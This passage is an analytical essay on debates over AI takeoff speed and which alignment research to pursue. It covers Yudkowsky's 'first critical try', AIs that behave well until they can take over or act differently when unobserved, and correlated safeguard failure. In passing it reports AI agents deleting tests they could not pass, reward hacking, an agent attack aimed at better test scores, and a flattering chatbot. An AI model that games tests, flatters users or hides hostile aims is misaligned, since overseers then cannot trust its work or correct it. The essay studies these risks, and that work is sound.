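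In late 2025 Hubinger thought the most worrying source of agents with lasting aims would be extensive training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. Little such training had been done by then. Companies now have a strong reason to study misbehaving agents, but they may have few examples of the kind Greenblatt thought they would learn most from.

### Who does alignment research?

David Krueger, an academic machine-learning researcher, strongly disagreed with Shlegeris's claim that in a fast takeoff, people motivated by existential risk should expect to cause most alignment research. He said that under most reasonable definitions of alignment, other people were already doing most of the research in 2022, and that believing otherwise reflected poorly on the community.

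If he is right, takeoff speed matters less to the choice of project, because people in a fast takeoff should look for gaps too. In the invented example of feedback efficiency and hard oversight, others had only a 5% chance of doing either project in the fast world. If that chance were above 43% for feedback efficiency and still 5% for hard oversight, hard oversight would be the better choice in that world too.

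Krueger suspected that the real dispute was about which research to count. Shlegeris might be counting only research likely to work on superintelligent systems, or only research by people who wanted to prevent extinction. Krueger replied that nobody knows which methods will scale, and that the community had been too dismissive of methods that look like hacks. Counting by motive would make the claim circular. A reader who disagreed asked Krueger for great examples of alignment research by people with other motives.

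Joe Collman tried to restate the question to make it relevant to the post. He suggested that the important question is whether people without this motive were already doing the kind of alignment research that would increase in a slow takeoff. He saw some hope that obvious problems with no hacky solution would eventually give companies an incentive to look for fundamental fixes, but he wouldn't want to rely on it.

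Counting researchers by employer wouldn't settle this today. The post describes a small group of people worried about AI risk working ahead of a much larger group in industry, but by 2026 many of the worried people worked for AI companies. OpenAI had ordinary product reasons to fix a flattering chatbot, while Hubinger first wrote his list of unsolved alignment problems for colleagues at Anthropic.

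If Anthropic is going to study sabotage by its own agents, someone choosing a project can work on something else, whatever the company's reasons. The reasons matter more for judging Shlegeris's post. He expected commercial pressure to produce a lot of alignment work, so work that happened because a company had hired people who were already worried doesn't fully count in his favor.

### Models that evaluate models

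Shlegeris's forecast about IDA, debate and adversarial training is more specific, so it is easier to check. Simple versions of these techniques came quickly. *Gemini* (2023), Google's first report on its Gemini models, describes prompting language models to write questions likely to draw out harmful answers. A model then revised the answers and chose between them, guided by written rules adapted from Google's content policy. By 2025 OpenAI was training models partly on ideal answers written by existing models, and it routinely had people attack important new models to find failures.

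Companies also began to test for the faults that worried Shlegeris's readers. Three years after his post, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its commercial Claude 4 models covered reward hacking and included the company's first detailed alignment assessment.

The ambitious versions have been much slower to arrive. Hubinger wrote in late 2025 that AI helped people check the long records of what a model had done, but mainly because there was so much to read; people could still understand all of it. Alignment training for released models relied heavily on human review, and he thought models were only then becoming capable enough for scalable oversight to begin. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are smarter than their supervisors, which was the purpose of IDA and debate. In 2022 Shlegeris had predicted that machine-learning researchers would put off work on overseeing hard-to-check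 tasks, and more than three years later they had barely started.

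## Objections: does gradual progress change what to do now?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Shlegeris's post but worried about what readers would take from it. Shlegeris had associated a fast takeoff with simply trying to solve a technical problem. Byrnes thought this approach would be extremely valuable even if everyone were certain that takeoff would be slow.

One of Byrnes's reasons was that some choices need many years' notice. Developers could favour a route to AGI that looked safer only if somebody had identified it long beforehand. He also imagined an airtight proof that nobody can make AGI safe with methods like today's, which would leave a worldwide ban as the only option. It would be far better to have that proof now than in five years, however gradual the takeoff.

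He also pointed out that nobody knows how long the research will take. If takeoff lasts N years and the research takes N + 1, people run out of time even when N is large. Byrnes thought that research needs calendar time as well as person-years, because adding people doesn't speed up every step. Early work could therefore matter even if almost all the research happens during takeoff, when many more people are doing it. Christiano had a similar reason for starting early. Suppose takeoff lasts four years and the research consists of five year-long steps, each of which depends on the one before. The research can finish in time if a small team takes the first step a year before takeoff, but not if a thousand researchers join in the final year instead.

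Even a finished solution has to reach everyone with a supercomputer, and they all have to apply it. Evolution and plate tectonics took decades to win general acceptance. Another reader, MaxRa, brought up bias in machine learning as an idea that caught on much faster. It's a good example of people quickly agreeing that a problem exists, but Byrnes's argument also requires them to understand and use a solution. Developers who agree that their models are biased can still disagree about what to do.

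Byrnes's reasons are compatible with looking for work that others will leave undone, and they suggest one place to look, research with many steps that have to happen in order. But they make the choice depend less on predicting what other people will do. A researcher who thinks a problem will take fifteen years has a good reason to start now, even if she has no idea which problems industry will notice.

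### Which world to plan for

Shlegeris explained how to choose research if takeoff is slow, but someone choosing a project doesn't know whether it will be. In an earlier post for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that safety researchers should generally plan for a fast takeoff, using a definition of takeoff close to Bostrom's.

They expected a slow takeoff to go better. Researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, and the total amount of safety work might grow to hundreds of times what people had done before. A project done today would then add little. In a fast takeoff, there would be much less safety work in total, so each project would add more.

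Shlegeris used this same premise about other people's work to choose between projects in a slow takeoff, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord used it to choose which takeoff to prepare for.

The invented example of feedback efficiency and hard oversight can combine the two choices. Let q be the probability of a slow takeoff. The expected value of each project is its value in each world, weighted by how likely that world is:

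- Feedback efficiency: 0.475(1 − q) + 0.05q
- Hard oversight: 0.285(1 − q) + 0.21q

These are equal when 0.19(1 − q) = 0.16q, or q is about 0.54. Hard oversight is the better choice when q is higher than that. The break-even point is a little over one half because choosing the wrong project loses more in the fast world (0.19) than in the slow one (0.16).

In 2018 Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. With q at two-thirds, hard oversight comes out ahead of feedback efficiency, 0.235 to 0.192. According to a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he now thinks a slow takeoff is only 40% likely, and with q at 40%, feedback efficiency is ahead, 0.305 to 0.255. However, Christiano was talking about the growth of world output, while the example depends on whether weaker AI has led other people to work on alignment. To a large extent it already has, so q is probably much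 closer to 1 here than Christiano's 40% suggests.

The calculation also gives preventing an AI takeover equal value in both worlds. A fast takeoff could leave a few people with extreme power even if AI never took over. If that risk made preventing a takeover worth a quarter less in the fast world, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.47.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also concluded that people should try to make takeoff slower when they get the chance, and thought safety researchers might be neglecting this. Anyone deciding on overall strategy therefore shouldn't assume a fast takeoff, because the decision might affect how likely one is. For example, researchers who keep describing the power of self-improving AI could encourage somebody to build it.

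### Years with human-level AI

In August 2025 MIRI reposted *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger of AI, on LessWrong. In it, MIRI claimed that once AI can do something at all, it very soon vastly outstrips any human at it. Ryan Greenblatt objected in the comments that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics, programming and several other things.

A defender of the essay admitted that it exaggerated. By the defender's count, Go programs took about eight years to go from playing at all to far surpassing every human, and chess programs took about forty. The defender suggested writing instead that within a handful of years people usually can't compete, and asked whether the essay's core point would still hold.

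Shlegeris thought gradual progress would make the argument for AI takeover substantially more complicated. If AIs that roughly match people at programming, machine-learning research and all other remote work exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, superintelligence will arrive in a very different world, where it is far more obvious that AI is a huge deal. People could use the human-level systems to work on alignment, study them to find out when serious misalignment appears, and give them jobs they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence. These systems might be misaligned too, but he thought people could probably control them.

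He still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. One of the Redwood researchers in the discussion thought a three-year window of this kind would make takeover about a third as likely.

A MIRI staff member who had helped with the essay replied that the window didn't change the conclusion. In the staff member's view, the stories about how people might use it all looked wild and seemed likely to fail together, so a long list of them was little comfort. Citing deep uncertainty about the future, the staff member wanted a moratorium because it would solve the most problems in the most worlds. Another commenter thought human-level AI made things harder in one way, because people would have to get two steps right instead of one.

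Shlegeris objected mainly to a missing step in the argument, and only partly to MIRI's recommendations. He compared the essay to a warning that the United States will be invaded on the East Coast, from someone who doesn't know which coast the enemy will choose and wants a bigger army either way. Naming the East Coast would still be a mistake, because it would make the warning harder for people to judge. The staff member answered that it wasn't clear the other coast was any better, and that the intended readers didn't know any geography. That may be a fair way to write for the public, but it isn't much use to someone choosing a research project, because the work Shlegeris recommends would take effect largely in the years that the essay leaves out.

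### The first critical try

Yudkowsky then joined the discussion and argued that those years wouldn't remove the main difficulty. He was concerned with the "first critical try", the first time a safety method must work on an AI that could take over if the method failed. He asked Shlegeris to imagine a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to defeat the army and burn everything down. People can learn a lot from the dragon while it is young and harmless, but they have to apply those lessons correctly to the adult the first time. Yudkowsky argued that this would still be true if the dragon took ten years to grow up, or if there were a hundred dragons with a hundred different owners.

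Shlegeris agreed that nobody could remove all the risk, but he thought Yudkowsky needed to show that the lessons would probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, because the differences between the two places rarely matter. Christiano had made a similar distinction, which the philosopher Will MacAskill repeats in a passage collected in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but denied that people can't learn anything from earlier failures. A commenter on Shlegeris's later book review thought this was unfair to Yudkowsky, who was closer to saying that people can't learn *enough*.

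MacAskill also disliked the idea of people trying to align a strong superintelligence by themselves. He imagined smaller steps, in which people align an AI slightly weaker than AGI, then work with that AI to align AGI, and so on. In a version of the dragon story that matched this view, the city would have some nearly grown dragons on its side.

Another participant said an AI might be worse than an ordinary untested machine because a capable enough system will know whether it has a real opportunity to take over, and may behave differently when it does. It would be like a satellite that runs one program on the ground and another after launch. Engineers could fix every fault in the first program and still have little idea what the second will do.

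Shlegeris's main reason to be afraid was that AIs already working against people may behave well until they can win. He therefore wanted to make sure that AIs weren't working against people by the time they could win, and he thought gradual progress could help. In reply, he distinguished the level of capability at which AIs start wanting to take over from the level at which they could succeed.

If AIs start plotting against people only at a capability level far above the one at which they could succeed, there is a period when they are better than people at everything but aren't plotting, so they can help with alignment. If they start plotting at a level far below the one at which they could succeed, people can study them while they are still too weak and find out which remedies work. The trouble comes when the two levels are about the same. How far apart they need to be depends on takeoff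 speed, because a gap that lasts three years in a gradual takeoff might last a week in a fast one.

Shlegeris saw no strong argument that AIs would become able to plot against people and able to overpower humanity at the same time. He noted that individual humans are smart enough to plot against other people but generally can't overpower humanity. He called his arguments plausible but not very robust. The participant who gave the satellite example pointed out that a wide gap also has a drawback, because lessons from studying far weaker AIs may not apply to the ones that could take over.

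The Hugging Face attack is evidence that some serious misbehaviour appears early enough to study. But the agents were trying to get a better test result, so the attack gives little evidence about when AIs would start wanting power for its own sake.

### Does every safeguard have to work?

Yudkowsky used illustrative numbers to explain why he expected failure even if progress was gradual. In his example, two dozen things change between AIs whose failures people can survive and AIs whose failures they can't. People notice milder versions of twelve of these changes earlier, and they foresee and look for another six. The last six surprise everyone and cause a third of the solutions that people have developed and tested to fail, and everyone dies.

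Shlegeris didn't see why so many things would change, since machine learning doesn't normally have many massive jumps. Another commenter asked why everyone would be dead if two-thirds of the solutions had worked. A good plan would have many safeguards that fail for different reasons, so that one working safeguard might be enough.

The answer makes a great difference to the odds. Take three independent safeguards, each of which has a one-in-three chance of failing:

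| What people need | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard works | 26/27, about 96% |
| At least two work | 20/27, about 74% |
| All three work | 8/27, about 30% |

If one working safeguard is enough, people fail only when all three fail, and the chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27.

The figure of 1/27 assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and there are good reasons to doubt that. The same few companies would probably design all of them, relying on the same assumptions and on experience with the same weaker models, so one unforeseen change could break them all. A hostile AI would also look for a weakness they shared. Safeguards can fail together even without an adversary. One commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* mentioned the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after cold stiffened the rubber seals in a booster. The joint that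 failed had a backup seal, but the cold affected that one too.

Suppose each of three safeguards still fails one time in three overall, but one time in ten a single surprise breaks them all. The chance that all three fail rises to about 12%, from about 4% if they failed independently. But if people need all three to work, their chance of success also rises, from about 30% to about 37%.

Doubts about independence therefore also weaken the case for confident pessimism. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about Yudkowsky's argument, illustrates this with 24 steps that each have a 95% chance of going right. If the steps are independent, the chance that they all go right is only 29%. Someone could similarly have argued that image generators were impossible by listing hands, birds and pleasing colours as separate things that each had to come out right, but one method learned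 all of them.

A commenter on the dialogue defended multiplying the probabilities of the steps, and said the mistake is to treat optional steps as required or to forget that success at the early steps should change the estimates for later ones. The commenter also thought that a company's safety team could have a misleading record. If the team notices and fixes one problem after another, people should become less confident that it will prevent the next one. By this standard, OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its flattering chatbot is weak evidence that the company could handle a critical try, because it acted only after the release.

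Yudkowsky was also pessimistic about what companies would do with the time. He pointed out that Claude Sonnet was already deleting tests it couldn't pass, and asked why there was no worldwide halt while people found better techniques. Shlegeris replied that companies would probably be wildly more reckless than he recommended. He was claiming only that the situation didn't rule out learning by trial and error. OpenAI later paused training, but this fell far short of a worldwide halt.

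One participant thought that reward hacking had already gone down as techniques improved, citing Anthropic's figures for its Claude 4 models. A later reply described GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 as much more prone to reward hacking than their predecessors, and better at it.

### The "big complication"

The month after this exchange, Shlegeris reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He complained that they moved back and forth between two claims. One, to which he was quite sympathetic, was that everyone would die if anybody built superintelligence with techniques like today's. The other, which is the book's title, leaves out the condition about techniques. He described two ways to get from the cautious claim to the title.

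The simpler way is to add that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, perhaps because weaker AI has little effect or because there is hardly any time left. Shlegeris used to argue this himself and once thought Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing it too.

Shlegeris now thought the authors were making a different argument, which has to address what he called "the big complication": superintelligence might be decades away, powerful AI might be available for some time before it, and researchers might have far more experience by then. To reach the conclusion in the book's title, the authors have to claim that none of this would change the outcome. Shlegeris thought they were confident of this but wrote almost nothing about it in the book. He rejected the claim because he expected the years before superintelligence to offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and he wanted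 most of the effort to go into using them.

This led him to different recommendations. The book proposes banning or restricting clusters of specialised AI chips, perhaps even those with only eight chips. Shlegeris found relatively incremental measures much more promising, and said elsewhere that changes in company behaviour could substantially reduce the risk without much help from governments. He didn't think the world was being careful enough, and he recommended the book to lay readers despite disagreeing with its thesis.

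Aaron Scher defended the book's proposals in the top comment on *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He agreed with the book that alignment research was still at the stage of alchemy, with no principled understanding of anything. As he understood Shlegeris, AI assistance was supposed to take the field from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. Scher considered this only moderately crazy, but he thought newcomers were right to be very worried by it. He also thought it was too demanding to criticise the book for not answering unpublished plans. Shlegeris had admitted in the review that the most thoughtful versions of these plans were mostly unpublished.

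If AIs do the research, they may get more done in three years than people would. In the discussion of MIRI's essay, Greenblatt imagined AIs that were well aligned, better than top human experts at research, and able to work at about fifty times human speed. If a company put a fifth of this labour into alignment, in two months it would get the equivalent of eight years' work by 10,000 top experts. This would also partly address Byrnes's concern about calendar time, at least for research that is mostly thinking. The MIRI staff member objected that Greenblatt was assuming the hardest part was already solved, because he started with aligned AIs.

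The disagreement came up again a few days after the review. In *The title is reasonable*, Raemon (2025) argued that people who expected understanding of AI to improve dramatically weren't disagreeing with the book, because its claim was only about something like current understanding. Greenblatt thought the authors plainly intended a broader claim than the one Raemon was defending. He expected huge amounts of AI labour to become available before superintelligence, and thought well-aligned early systems could probably align their successors. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that anyone could get so much alignment work out of AI without first pausing or substantially slowing its development. Greenblatt still disagreed, but realised he hadn't properly analysed whether alignment could keep up if only about 5% of the effort went into it. After thinking through some examples, he expected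 to raise his estimate of the risk.
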